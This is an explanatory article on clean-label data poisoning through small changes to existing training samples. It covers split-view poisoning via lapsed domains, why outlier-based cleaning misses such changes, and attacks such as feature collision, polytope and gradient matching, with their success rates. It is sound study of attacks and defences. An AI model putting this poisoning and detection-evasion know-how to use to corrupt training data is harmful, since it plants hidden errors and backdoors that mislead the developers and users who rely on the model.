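# Small Changes to Existing Training Samples: How They Shift a Model's Decisions and Why Outlier Tests Miss Them

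## Altered and injected training samples

Data poisoning means tampering with a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. In the familiar, crude forms, the attacker adds junk to a dataset or swaps some of its labels. A subtler form leaves every label alone and slightly changes the data themselves, such as the brightness of some pixels in a photograph, a word in a document or an income in a table. The dataset still contains the expected number of items, and each one is plausible and correctly labelled.

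### Six loans and a decision boundary

Suppose a lender has records of six past loans. Each record is one sample, with a single feature, the borrower's yearly income in thousands of dollars, and a label, "defaulted" or "repaid". The three borrowers who defaulted earned 20, 24 and 30. The three who repaid earned 40, 46 and 50. The lender wants a model that predicts a new applicant's label from their income.

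A very simple model computes a score, w × income + b, and predicts "repaid" when the score is above zero and "defaulted" when it is below. To train it, the lender writes the labels as numbers (−1 for defaulted, +1 for repaid), squares the gap between each sample's score and its label, and adds up the six squares. This total, called the loss, measures how badly the model fits the data, and training finds the w and b that make it smallest. For these six loans, the score then crosses zero at an income of exactly 35. This is the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes. With equal numbers of both labels, this loss always puts the boundary at the average income.

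Real models differ mainly in scale. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, so the boundary is a surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A neural network may have millions of parameters, and no formula gives their best values, so training adjusts them in small steps. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write one step as θ ← θ − αg, where θ is all the parameters, α is the step size, and g is the average gradient of the loss over a small batch of samples, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Because g depends on both the features and the labels of those samples, someone who changes either one changes where training ends up without editing the model directly.

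### What an attacker can do to a dataset

An attacker with access to the lender's records has five options. There are only six loans, so we can work out the effect of each option.

| Move | What happens to the six loans | Defaulted / repaid afterwards | Decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 / 3 | 35.0 |
| Change features | The three defaulted incomes each rise by 2 | 3 / 3 | 36.0 |
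| Change a label | The repaid loan at 40 becomes "defaulted" | 4 / 2 | 39.8 |
| Change both | That same loan becomes "defaulted" at 42 | 4 / 2 | 40.4 |
| Add a sample | A new defaulted loan appears at 32 | 4 / 3 | 36.2 |
| Delete a sample | The repaid loan at 40 disappears | 3 / 2 | 36.5 |

Any of these moves would make the lender refuse an applicant on 35.5 whom the model trained on unaltered data accepts. The two that change a label shift the boundary furthest, but both mark a loan as defaulted when the lender's payment history shows it was repaid. Changing the features, the focus here, is the only move that keeps the counts the same and every label true.

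In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) likewise sort attacks into label-only, feature-only, and label-and-feature attacks. Sosnin and colleagues express this as a formula in which the attacker may modify up to n samples, moving each feature by at most ε and each label by at most ν. Setting ε to zero leaves only label changes, and setting ν to zero leaves only feature changes. The number ε is called the perturbation budget, and it is 2 in the loan example. For images, researchers usually measure it in steps on a pixel's colour scale, which runs from 0 to 255. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) worked mostly with a budget of 8.

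An attack is "clean-label" if its samples still carry the label that a careful person would give them. A feature-only attack meets this definition only if its budget keeps each change small enough to preserve the sample's content. For example, replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a lorry while keeping the label "dog" makes the label wrong.

### What the attacker wants

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, illustrates the possible aims of an attack with a classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. An indiscriminate attack rotates the decision boundary, so the model starts to misclassify stop signs in general. A targeted attack barely moves the boundary, but makes the model classify one particular stop sign as a speed-limit sign. A backdoor attack trains the model to respond to a trigger pattern, such as a sticker,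 and the model classifies stop signs correctly until the attacker puts the sticker on one.

Ordinary testing can reveal a successful indiscriminate attack because the error rate rises, but it can miss a targeted one. In an early demonstration, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) changed a classifier's answer on chosen pictures of dogs and fish. Its overall test accuracy, initially 99.5%, fell by an average of 0.2%, which is too small a drop to prompt an investigation. A backdoor is just as hard to notice on clean test data, but the attacker must control the input later to add the trigger.

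Targeted attacks may fail on physical objects. Geiping and colleagues give the example of a traveller who wants a luggage scanner to classify one particular bag as safe. In their experiments, and in those of Shafahi and colleagues, the attacker had the exact image that the model would later misclassify. Cinà and colleagues object that a real camera would photograph the bag in different light and from a different angle, and that nobody has shown the attack to work under those conditions. This objection is strong for scanners and road signs but much weaker for a file that the attacker submits digitally.

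Cinà and colleagues point out that the indiscriminate clean-label attacks that work against neural networks through small changes to samples assume an attacker who can perturb nearly the whole training set. They call this a very demanding setting.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Sosnin and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the data, the model and the order in which training will use the samples. Geiping and colleagues assume the attacker knows the type of network but not its random starting values. An attacker who knows even less can train a stand-in model and prepare the changes against it, hoping they also work on the target model.

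### Altered or injected?

Researchers use the terms for altering and injecting samples loosely. Geiping and colleagues change images in place, so the training set stays the same size, but they write in the caption of their opening figure that the changed images "are inserted into a dataset". In the abstract of *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) describe attacks that "inject malicious examples", although the attacker in their formal description replaces existing ones. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) has the same mismatch, with "introducing" in the prose and replacement in the mathematics. Cinà and colleagues have the opposite mismatch. Their prose allows for "injecting new malicious samples or perturbing existing ones", but their notation defines the poisoned dataset as the clean one plus extra samples.

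Shafahi and colleagues, whose paper gave clean-label attacks their name, took a real photograph from the test set, changed it slightly, and added it to a training set of 1,800 images. The result counts as an injected sample because the photograph was not already in the training set.

The difference between altered and injected samples matters to the person who has to judge a dataset. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) treats deleting k samples and inserting k new ones as equivalent to modifying k samples, which is right for the trained model because training uses only the final dataset. But two separate properties determine which checks could work, and the word "poisoned" covers both.

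A training sample made by slightly changing a genuine one keeps nearly everything that makes real data look real, such as the grain of a photograph, an ordinary combination of income and age, or the correct label. A check for implausible content therefore has little to detect, whether the altered sample replaces the original or is added alongside it.

The other property of an altered sample is that it replaces one with the same label. The size of the dataset and the number of samples in each class stay the same, so counting samples doesn't reveal the change. Replacement also removes the original sample's influence on the decision boundary. However, somebody may still have a copy of the original, and comparing the two could reveal the alteration, whereas an injected sample has no original to compare it with.

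From here on, an altered sample means an existing training sample that an attacker has changed slightly. This excludes the picture that Shafahi and colleagues used, because it was added to the training set rather than put in place of an existing sample. It also excludes a sample swapped for something unrelated under the same label, because that change is not small. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), a paper on training guarantees, distinguishes bounded manipulation, removal and replacement, and notes that replacement generalises the other two. A guarantee against arbitrary replacement therefore also covers small changes to the same number of samples, but the reverse does not hold.

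### Who can change a sample that is already there

For one common kind of dataset, an attacker can alter existing training samples without breaking into the defender's database. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) clearly distinguish injecting new samples from perturbing existing ones, but they set perturbing aside as "perhaps less realistic" because they assume it requires such a break-in.

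Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists addresses and captions for some 400 million pictures, and anyone who wants to train on them must download them from those addresses. The dataset's publishers cannot stop the pictures from changing before then. The owner of a web page can replace a picture at any time, and when a domain name lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user see different data under the same entry. They examined ten such datasets and found that an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each for $60 a year, which for LAION-400M is roughly 40,000 pictures.

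Older datasets were more exposed, as one would expect: 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, from 2021, sat on expired domains, against 6.48% in PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010. But a new dataset was not safe either. On the day COYO-700M came out, lapsed domains for sale at under $1,000 in total already hosted 0.1% of its images, because collecting it had taken nearly a year. To find out whether people still download these sets, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. (They served only error messages.)

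Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of LAION-400M, kept the captions, and trained a model on the result. They succeeded in 60% of their attempts to make the model misclassify a chosen image. This is strong evidence that control over a tiny share of the images is enough for an attack, but weaker evidence that slightly altering those images would be. The attack is feature-only because a domain owner can change an image but not its caption, although the new image need not resemble the old one. The experiment does not show how much the same access would achieve within a small perturbation budget.

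They also looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching for domains whose owners and images had both changed. In CC3M, a set of about three million captioned images for which they had the original files, the only suspicious case was a domain reseller who returned an advertisement for every image. They found no suspicious cases in LAION-400M, but there they had only numerical summaries of the original images, and a small enough change to an image could leave its summary almost the same.

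Some dataset maintainers have responded by publishing hashes, fingerprints that no longer match if a single bit of a file changes. Carlini and colleagues reported that six datasets, CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B, now come with a hash of each image. They also added an option to check these hashes to img2dataset, the most widely used download tool. Yet three large datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, came without hashes. Some later projects avoid the problem by design. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) has its own archive of the images, which is possible because they are in the public domain. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a small dataset for detecting dog droppings, ties each version to a hash of its contents.

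According to *Theia* (2026), users of Incidents1M, a collection of disaster images, still have to download the pictures from their original addresses, many of which are dead. The download system that *Theia* describes guards against truncated files and error pages saved under an image's name. These checks address accidental faults, not a complete and valid picture that differs slightly from the one the annotators saw.

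Many language datasets draw on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so someone who edits an article just before the snapshot gets the edit into the dataset even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits, that an attacker could have altered the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower.

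The remaining routes involve people and devices that the dataset's owner trusts. Zeng and colleagues point to data vendors, marketplaces and crowdsourcing platforms, any of which can deliver samples that someone has already changed. *Resilient Linear Classification* (2017) describes an attacker who can read all of an organisation's data but can alter only what comes from devices with a particular vulnerability, which is a fair description of an attack through a compromised sensor. An insider can also edit the database itself, which is the case Lu and colleagues considered. Carlini and colleagues exclude insiders from their analysis by assuming that maintainers are honest. This assumption matters because a hash computed after the tampering will match the tampered file and so won't reveal the change.

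### The premise behind cleaning

The usual response to a suspect dataset is sanitisation, which means removing suspicious samples before training. Many methods give each sample an outlier score, which measures how much it differs from the rest of the data, and discard the highest-scoring ones. The reasoning, according to Cinà and colleagues, is that harmful samples "have to be different from the rest of the training points", since otherwise they would have no effect on training.

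In the six-loan example, suppose a sample's outlier score is its distance from the average of its class. Before the attack, the defaulted incomes are 20, 24 and 30, and their scores are 4.7, 0.7 and 5.3. The attack raises each of these incomes by 2, to 22, 26 and 32. Their average also rises by 2, so the scores stay the same, although the boundary moves from 35 to 36. The score misses the change because it compares the altered samples with one another and not with their originals.

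If the attacker can change only one loan, its income has to go from 30 to 36 to move the boundary by the same amount, and its distance from the class average rises from 5.3 to 9.3. The premise therefore holds for an attacker who controls few samples and needs a large effect from each, but it weakens as the same total effect is spread over more samples. This tradeoff is less clear in thousands of dimensions, where a change can be small in every feature and still have a large effect on what a network computes.

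Zeng and colleagues accept a milder form of the premise, that existing attacks inevitably shift the overall data distribution, even where single samples look normal. If so, there is something to detect, but scoring samples one at a time may not reveal it. Removing suspect samples can also reduce accuracy and discard useful data. Han and colleagues therefore set three requirements for a cleaned dataset: the attack fails, accuracy stays close to that of a model trained on the original data, and few samples are lost. They observe that discarding most of the data would be enough to meet the first. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues matched published defences to attacks and found sanitisation results for most kinds of poisoning. The few exceptions included indiscriminate clean-label attacks, in which the attacker slightly alters each sample in a large part of the dataset.

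## How small changes to images move a decision boundary

In the six-loan example, the attacker had to raise three incomes by 2 each to move the boundary by 1. Each loan had only one feature, but an image has thousands, and an attacker who changes all of them together can move the boundary much further with a tiny change to each.

### An example with 1,000 features

Suppose a dataset has two classes, A and B, and each sample has 1,000 features. Within each class, every feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. The classes differ only in the average of each feature, which is +0.05 for A and −0.05 for B. A classifier that used only one feature would be wrong 48% of the time, barely better than guessing.

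A nearest-centroid classifier uses all 1,000 features. It computes the average, or centroid, of each class and assigns a new sample to the class with the closer centroid. Here, that means adding up a sample's features and predicting A if the total is above zero. A's totals average 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, and B's average −50. Because the features vary independently, their variations partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is √1,000, or 31.6. The boundary at zero is therefore 50 ÷ 31.6 = 1.58 standard deviations from the average of each class, and 5.7% of each class falls on the wrong side.

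An attacker now lowers every feature by 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation, in 20% of A's samples and leaves the labels unchanged. This lowers A's centroid by 20% of 0.1, from 0.05 to 0.03 in every feature. The point halfway between the two centroids drops from 0 to −0.01 in every feature, so the boundary on the total drops from 0 to −10, a shift towards B of 10 ÷ 31.6 = 0.32 standard deviations of the total.

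| On new, unaltered samples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary on the total | 0 | −10 |
| Distance from A's average, in standard deviations | 1.58 | 1.90 |
| Distance from B's average, in standard deviations | 1.58 | 1.26 |
| Errors on A | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Errors on B | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Errors overall, if the classes are equally common | 5.7% | 6.6% |

The direction of the shift may look backwards at first. The altered samples moved towards B but kept the label A, so the classifier now treats more of the space near B as belonging to A. New samples from A benefit from this, while the error rate on B nearly doubles. Since the overall error rate rises by less than one percentage point, someone who tracks only that figure could easily put the change down to chance. (If the attacker altered every A sample in this way, the two centroids would coincide and the classifier would have nothing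 to go on.)

### Why tiny changes add up

The same arithmetic works for any linear score, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If an attacker can change each feature by at most ε, they raise the score most by moving every feature by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Reversing these moves lowers the score most. In either case, the score changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this to explain why tiny changes to an input can fool a trained model, and noted that the effect grows with the number of features even though ε stays the same.

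In the example, every weight is 1 and ε is 0.1, so each altered sample's total falls by 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. This moves an average member of A from +50 to −50, into the middle of B.

The changes have to be aligned for this to work. If the attacker instead moved each feature up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the total would typically change by only about 3. They would cancel further when the classifier averaged many samples to find the centroid. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same contrast when they tried to protect a classifier of handwritten digits, which misclassified 89.4% of digits with aligned changes. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size left this figure between 86% and 91%, but training on aligned changes cut it to 17.9%. Two changes within the same perturbation budget can therefore have very different effects.

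The shift also grows with the number of features. With one feature, altering 20% of A by 0.1 would move the boundary by 0.01 standard deviations. With 1,000 features it would move by 0.32, and with the 3,072 features of a small colour photograph, by 0.55. These figures assume the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not, so they show the trend rather than what would happen with real photographs.

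It is less certain whether this explains the behaviour of deep networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted", but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested its main assumption, that a network behaves almost linearly between an image and its altered version. Contrary to that assumption, the network was much less linear in the aligned direction than in a random one.

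The sum of absolute weights is therefore exact for a linear classifier but only a rough guide for a deep network. An attacker can largely get around this by making a very small change, recalculating the best direction, and repeating. The last layer of most image classifiers is also linear, and several of the attacks below work by controlling its input.

### Altering a training image to change one answer

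In a typical image classifier, many layers turn the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, called the learned representation, and a final linear layer draws the decision boundary among these numbers. Developers with little data often use transfer learning, which means they take the early layers from a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset, keep them fixed, and train only the final layer on their own samples. An attacker with a copy of the same public network can then compute the exact representation of each altered image.

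Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used this setting to show that invisible changes to existing training images can change a network's answers. They used the influence function, a tool from 1970s statistics that estimates how a small change to one training sample would affect the trained model, without retraining it. For an attack, the estimate combines how the pixels of a training image affect its loss gradient with respect to the parameters, how far the parameters shift in response, and how much that shift raises the loss on the chosen test image. The result is then divided by the number of training samples, which is one reason to expect, as Koh and Liang do, that such attacks are harder on large datasets.

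Researchers trained the final layer of Inception v3, a widely used image network, to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591, they tried to make the network get it wrong by altering one existing training image, without adding new ones, and succeeded for 335 (57%). Altering two training images was enough for 77% of the test images, and altering ten was enough for all but one.

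The most effective training image to alter was the one the network had classified with the least confidence. It showed both a dog and a fish, and the network's confidence in its label was only 77%, compared with at least 90% for every other training image. By altering this image alone, Koh and Liang changed the network's prediction for 16 of 30 pictures of Koh's dog.

The altered images moved in pixel space by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centroid of its class, but in the learned representation they moved by about as much as that distance. A negligible change to the original data can therefore cause a large change in the numbers that the final layer uses.

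Koh and Liang describe their altered images as having the same 8-bit representation as the originals. Saving both as ordinary 8-bit files would therefore make them identical, which limits what the experiment shows about datasets of such files. Shafahi and colleagues, however, describe the limit on pixel changes in the same experiment as 2 steps out of 255, which would survive saving in a format that keeps pixel values exactly. Later attacks allow changes of 8 steps or more.

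### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues found a simpler method that does not require estimating how the whole model will respond. The attacker chooses a target image t for the model to misclassify, and a base image b from the class that is to be the wrong answer. If the target is a fish and the wrong answer is "dog", the base is a picture of a dog. The attacker then looks for the image x that minimises

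‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the learned representation of x. The expression ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² is small when the network represents the new image almost exactly as it represents the fish. The expression ‖x − b‖² is small when the pixels are still close to those of the original dog. The number β sets the balance between them: raising it makes the picture look cleaner but leaves its representation further from the fish. This is called a feature collision, although "feature" here means a number in the learned representation and not a pixel.

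Before training, the network would classify the resulting picture as a fish. A careful person would label it "dog", so training moves the boundary until the picture is on the dog side. The target fish has nearly the same representation, so it ends up on the dog side too. The training loss does not penalise this error, because the target is not in the training set. However, the dog picture's neighbours in the learned representation are mostly fish. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses this to detect the picture.

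Shafahi and colleagues tested this on the same network and the same task of telling dogs from fish. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different test image as the target and one extra picture in the training set. All 1,099 succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. The extra picture rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, but overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Their success rate was also 100% when they limited the change to 2 steps out of 255.

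The boundary can rotate by 23 degrees with little effect on accuracy because the learned representation has 2,048 dimensions and there are only 1,801 training images, so the boundary can turn in many directions without crossing any of the images. For the same reason, the final layer can fit every training image perfectly, including the extra one. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% success is not generally possible in transfer learning. With more training images than weights, fitting the extra image might mean getting others wrong, and the boundary might not move as far.

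Shafahi and colleagues compare their 100% success rate with the 57% that Koh and Liang achieved with one image, but the two experiments differ in more than method. Koh and Liang had to alter an existing training image, whereas Shafahi and colleagues injected a new sample. The mechanism would be the same for an altered image, but the experiment does not show how often the attack would succeed.

### Why full retraining is harder

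Feature collision depends on the learned representation staying the same as it was when the attacker prepared the image. If the developer trains all the layers, the representation changes.

Shafahi and colleagues tried this with a small network and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. They started from their own trained weights and retrained every layer. In one test, the target was an aeroplane and the base was a frog. At first the altered frog had the same representation as the aeroplane, as intended. During retraining, the early layers changed until the altered frog was back among the other frogs, while the aeroplane stayed among the aeroplanes. The attack failed, and the decision boundary hardly moved.

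To overcome this, they used about 50 pictures, each made from a different base image, and blended a faint copy of the target into every one. Separating all of these from the target is much harder for the network than separating one. With 50 pictures of dogs, they made the network misclassify a chosen bird in about 60% of trials. The boundary still rotated by only a fraction of a degree, but the representation changed and moved the target in among the dogs.

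Attacks on unusual targets succeeded more often. When the targets were the 50 aeroplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence, 70% of attacks succeeded, compared with 53% for aeroplanes chosen at random.

Shafahi and colleagues blended the target into these pictures at 30% opacity, which can change a pixel by as much as 76 steps out of 255, more than what is usually meant by a slight change. They argue that a labeller who does not know the target would probably not notice, and at this image size that may be true. But the 60% figure is not evidence that a limit of 8 steps per pixel would be enough.

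### Surrounding the target

Feature collision has another weakness even when the developer trains only the final layer. Two networks trained on the same data represent images differently, so an image that collides with the target in the attacker's network may not do so in the developer's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that requiring a collision in several networks at once imposes hundreds or thousands of constraints on each image, and that meeting them often means adding recognisable parts of the target. In one of their examples, almost a whole fish appeared in an image of a hook.

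Their alternative, the convex polytope attack, uses several altered images and only requires the target to lie somewhere between them. A linear classifier that predicts "repaid" for incomes of 40 and 50 must also predict "repaid" for 45, and the same is true in any number of dimensions. Zhu and colleagues prove that every linear classifier that gives the altered images a certain label will give the target the same label exactly when

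f(t) = c₁f(x₁) + c₂f(x₂) + … + cₖf(xₖ)

where x₁ to xₖ are the altered images and the c's are positive or zero and add up to 1. Geometrically, this means that the target lies inside the shape that has the altered images as its corners. None of them needs to be close to the target, so the attacker can make smaller or less conspicuous changes to each, and the target has a whole region in which to land.

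In the main experiment, the attacker did not have the developer's network and prepared the images on substitute networks. The attacker altered five pictures of ships among 500 training images to make the final layer classify a chosen frog as a ship. The attack succeeded in about half of the trials or more on most of the networks that Zhu and colleagues tried, while feature collision never succeeded in more than half. When they trained all the layers, the success rate fell to almost zero. Surrounding the target in the outputs of several layers, instead of just the last, raised it to above 60%, but only for types of network that were among the substitutes. The attack remained very difficult on GoogLeNet, whose structure is rather different.

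Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Bullseye Polytope* that the search for suitable c's stops improving once the target is just inside the shape. The target therefore tends to end up near the edge, where a small difference between the attacker's network and the developer's can put it outside. They instead set every c to 1/k from the start, which places the target at the average of the altered images and removes the slowest part of the calculation. When the developer retrained all the layers, the success rate was 26.75% higher on average than with the convex polytope attack, and preparing the images was 12 times faster.

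They also partly answered Cinà and colleagues' objection about real cameras, though only for still photographs and with the early layers fixed. By surrounding several photographs of the same object at once, they caused misclassification in 49.56% of cases on photographs not used in the attack.

### Gradient matching

All the attacks described so far target where samples end up in a learned representation. The attack by Geiping and colleagues targets the training steps instead, so it is better suited to a network that a developer trains from scratch.

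The attacker must find changes to the training images that cause a model trained on them to misclassify the target. This problem is nested because each candidate set of changes needs its own training run, which is far too slow for a deep network. An attacker without restrictions would add the target to the training set with the wrong label, and training would then move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss for that label. The actual attacker cannot add the target, but can try to alter other images so that training moves the parameters in the same direction.

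Call the gradient of the loss for the target with its wrong label g(target), and the sum of the gradients for the altered images with their correct labels g(altered). Geiping and colleagues adjust the altered images, within the perturbation budget, to minimise

1 − g(target) · g(altered) ÷ (‖g(target)‖ ‖g(altered)‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the whole expression is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the gradients do not affect the result, which is helpful because these lengths vary greatly during training. Each gradient covers the parameters of every layer, so the method does not assume that any layer stays fixed.

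Geiping and colleagues prove that if the angle between the overall training gradient and g(target) stays below 90 degrees, and the steps are small enough, every step of ordinary training also lowers the loss for the wrong label. The angle is not guaranteed to stay below 90 degrees, because the attacker matches the gradients for one set of parameters, from a network that has already finished training, while the developer's network starts from random values and passes through many others. They therefore measured the angle throughout training. On unaltered data, it rose above 90 degrees after the early phase, so ordinary training worked against the attacker. With the altered images, it stayed below 90 degrees to the end.

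They then compared the methods by altering 1% of CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16 and training ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, from scratch. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 3.75% for the bullseye attack's objective and 1.25% for that of feature collision. On a shallower network with a budget of 32, the success rates were much closer, at 86%, 79% and 53% respectively. This fits the earlier finding that deep networks can separate the altered images from the target when all their layers are free to change.

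The method also works on a larger dataset, ImageNet, which has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05% of them with a budget of 8 and succeeded in 80% of trials. Preparing the images took less than four hours on a graphics processor. They estimate that MetaPoison, an earlier method that simulates several training steps, would have needed more than 500 days. They also uploaded an altered ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing what kind of network it uses. With 0.1% of the images altered and a budget of 32, the wrong label was among the model's top five answers in all five runs but came first in only one.

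A small percentage of altered images can be a large share of one class, because the attack alters only images from the class it wants the model to wrongly predict. With 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, each class is 0.1% of the dataset, so 0.05% of the dataset is half of one class. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, 1% of the dataset is a tenth of one class. Someone investigating why a model misclassifies an otter as a Labrador should therefore check the Labrador training images rather than the otters, and should expect a sizeable share of the Labrador images to be altered.

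### How the attacks fare under ordinary training

Most of these success rates come from researchers who chose their own networks, training procedures and budgets. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the original experiments as faithfully as they could, but chose the images and classes at random and ran 100 trials of each. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials and convex polytope in 88% before they changed the conditions.

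Developers usually crop and flip training images at random on each pass, a practice called data augmentation, because it makes the model more accurate. The original experiments did not use it. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added it, the attacks' success rates fell from 92% to 51% for feature collision and from 88% to 19% for convex polytope.

Augmentation was not the only thing that changed, however. They also normalised the pixel values where the original had not, and replaced Adam, the procedure that had turned gradients into parameter updates, with the more common stochastic gradient descent. Their appendix reports a run with augmentation and normalisation but still with Adam, in which feature collision succeeded in 42% of trials and convex polytope in 37%. The change of procedure therefore cannot explain the drop for feature collision, which did slightly better with stochastic gradient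 descent, but it probably explains part of the drop for convex polytope. (The appendix also gives 12% instead of 19% for convex polytope in the main comparison.)

Augmentation is not a reliable defence either. Geiping and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of gradient matching on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5% when they had prepared the altered images without accounting for it. When they included random crops and flips in the preparation, the success rate returned to 91%. An attacker can easily guess that a developer will use augmentation, so the lower figures are probably a sign that the older attacks were fragile.

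Other ordinary changes reduced attack success at least as much. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 4% when ResNet-18 replaced the small network of the original experiment, and to 7% when the target was a mirror image of the one the attacker had used. Convex polytope still succeeded on 40% of mirrored targets.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that some of the supposedly clean images were plainly distorted. Feature collision had made one cat unrecognisable, and convex polytope had covered an aeroplane in heavy noise. Both attacks allowed such distortion, since feature collision penalises large changes without forbidding them, and the convex polytope experiments had a budget of 25.5. An attack that depends on an unrecognisable picture is not clean-label. When the researchers imposed a budget of 8, feature collision succeeded in 7% of trials, but convex polytope still succeeded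 in 80%.

A standard test then allowed a fair comparison by using a budget of 8, data augmentation and randomly chosen images. For transfer learning on CIFAR-10, the attacker could alter 25 of 2,500 training images, and for training from scratch, 500 of 50,000.

| Attack success rate on CIFAR-10 | Final layer only, attacker has the network | Final layer only, attacker lacks the network | All layers from scratch |
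|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The attacker's knowledge of the network makes more difference here than the choice of method. Bullseye polytope succeeds in most trials when the developer uses a public network that the attacker can copy, and in fewer than one in ten otherwise. The 26% success rate for gradient matching is an average over three networks. The method succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, the type the attacker had used to prepare the images, but in only 8% on VGG11, an older design. Geiping and colleagues raised the rate on VGG11 to 35% by preparing the images on several types of network at once, so an attacker who can guess which types the developer might use has less need to know the exact one.

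The ranking also depends on the dataset. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%. They ran only 25 trials of each, too few to be sure which is better, but the 44% is far above the 2.3% on CIFAR-10.

The effect of altering a fixed percentage of images depends on the size of the dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the altered share at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%. A claim that an attack works "with 1% of the data" is therefore hard to apply to another dataset without knowing how many images were altered.

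They also questioned whether an attacker could supply enough images in practice. They searched Google Images for the name of each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source for each class provided between 5 and 14 of them. By this measure, the owner of one website could not alter half of an ImageNet class. Someone who buys lapsed domains, as Carlini and colleagues did, can combine many sources, but enough of those domains would still need to have pictures of the right class.

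In the most recent comparison, from October 2026, Han and colleagues altered 500 CIFAR-10 images with budgets of 8 to 22 and measured how often three attacks succeeded without any defence. When the attacker knew the network's early layers, feature collision succeeded 15–35% of the time and bullseye polytope 95–100%. Gradient matching succeeded 75–100% of the time against networks trained from scratch.

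## Altered text and numerical data

A perturbation budget has to be defined separately for each kind of data. A pixel value can change by a few steps out of 255, but text has no equivalent small step, since an attacker can replace "film" with "movie" but cannot make it slightly more like "movie". Numbers in a table can change gradually, but a change of 8 is large for an age and negligible for an income in dollars. Values in different columns also often have to be consistent with one another.

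### Words as lists of numbers

A neural network cannot compute with words, so its first layer replaces each word with a list of numbers, called a word embedding or word vector. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, as in gradient matching. Later layers combine the word vectors into an embedding of the whole sentence, a learned representation like those of images.

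An attack that "moves an embedding" can mean several things, and they leave evidence in different places.

| What the attacker changes | What moves | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of one labelled sample | The embedding of that sample | In the sample, which differs from its original |
| Which words occur together in a large body of text | The vector that training gives to a word | Spread over many texts |
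| The vectors stored in a trained model | A word's vector, without any training | In the model file, while the data stay as they were |

Rewording a sample is the closest equivalent of altering a photograph. Suppose a classifier represents a ten-word review by the average of its word vectors. Replacing one word moves this average by a tenth of the difference between the old vector and the new one. If each word has five acceptable synonyms, the attacker can choose from 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions of the review. Some will lie closer than the original to the attacker's target point, as in a feature collision. However, the attacker is limited to these versions, and even the closest may not be close enough. As long as the meaning stays the same, the label stays true, and the result is an altered sample in the sense used here.

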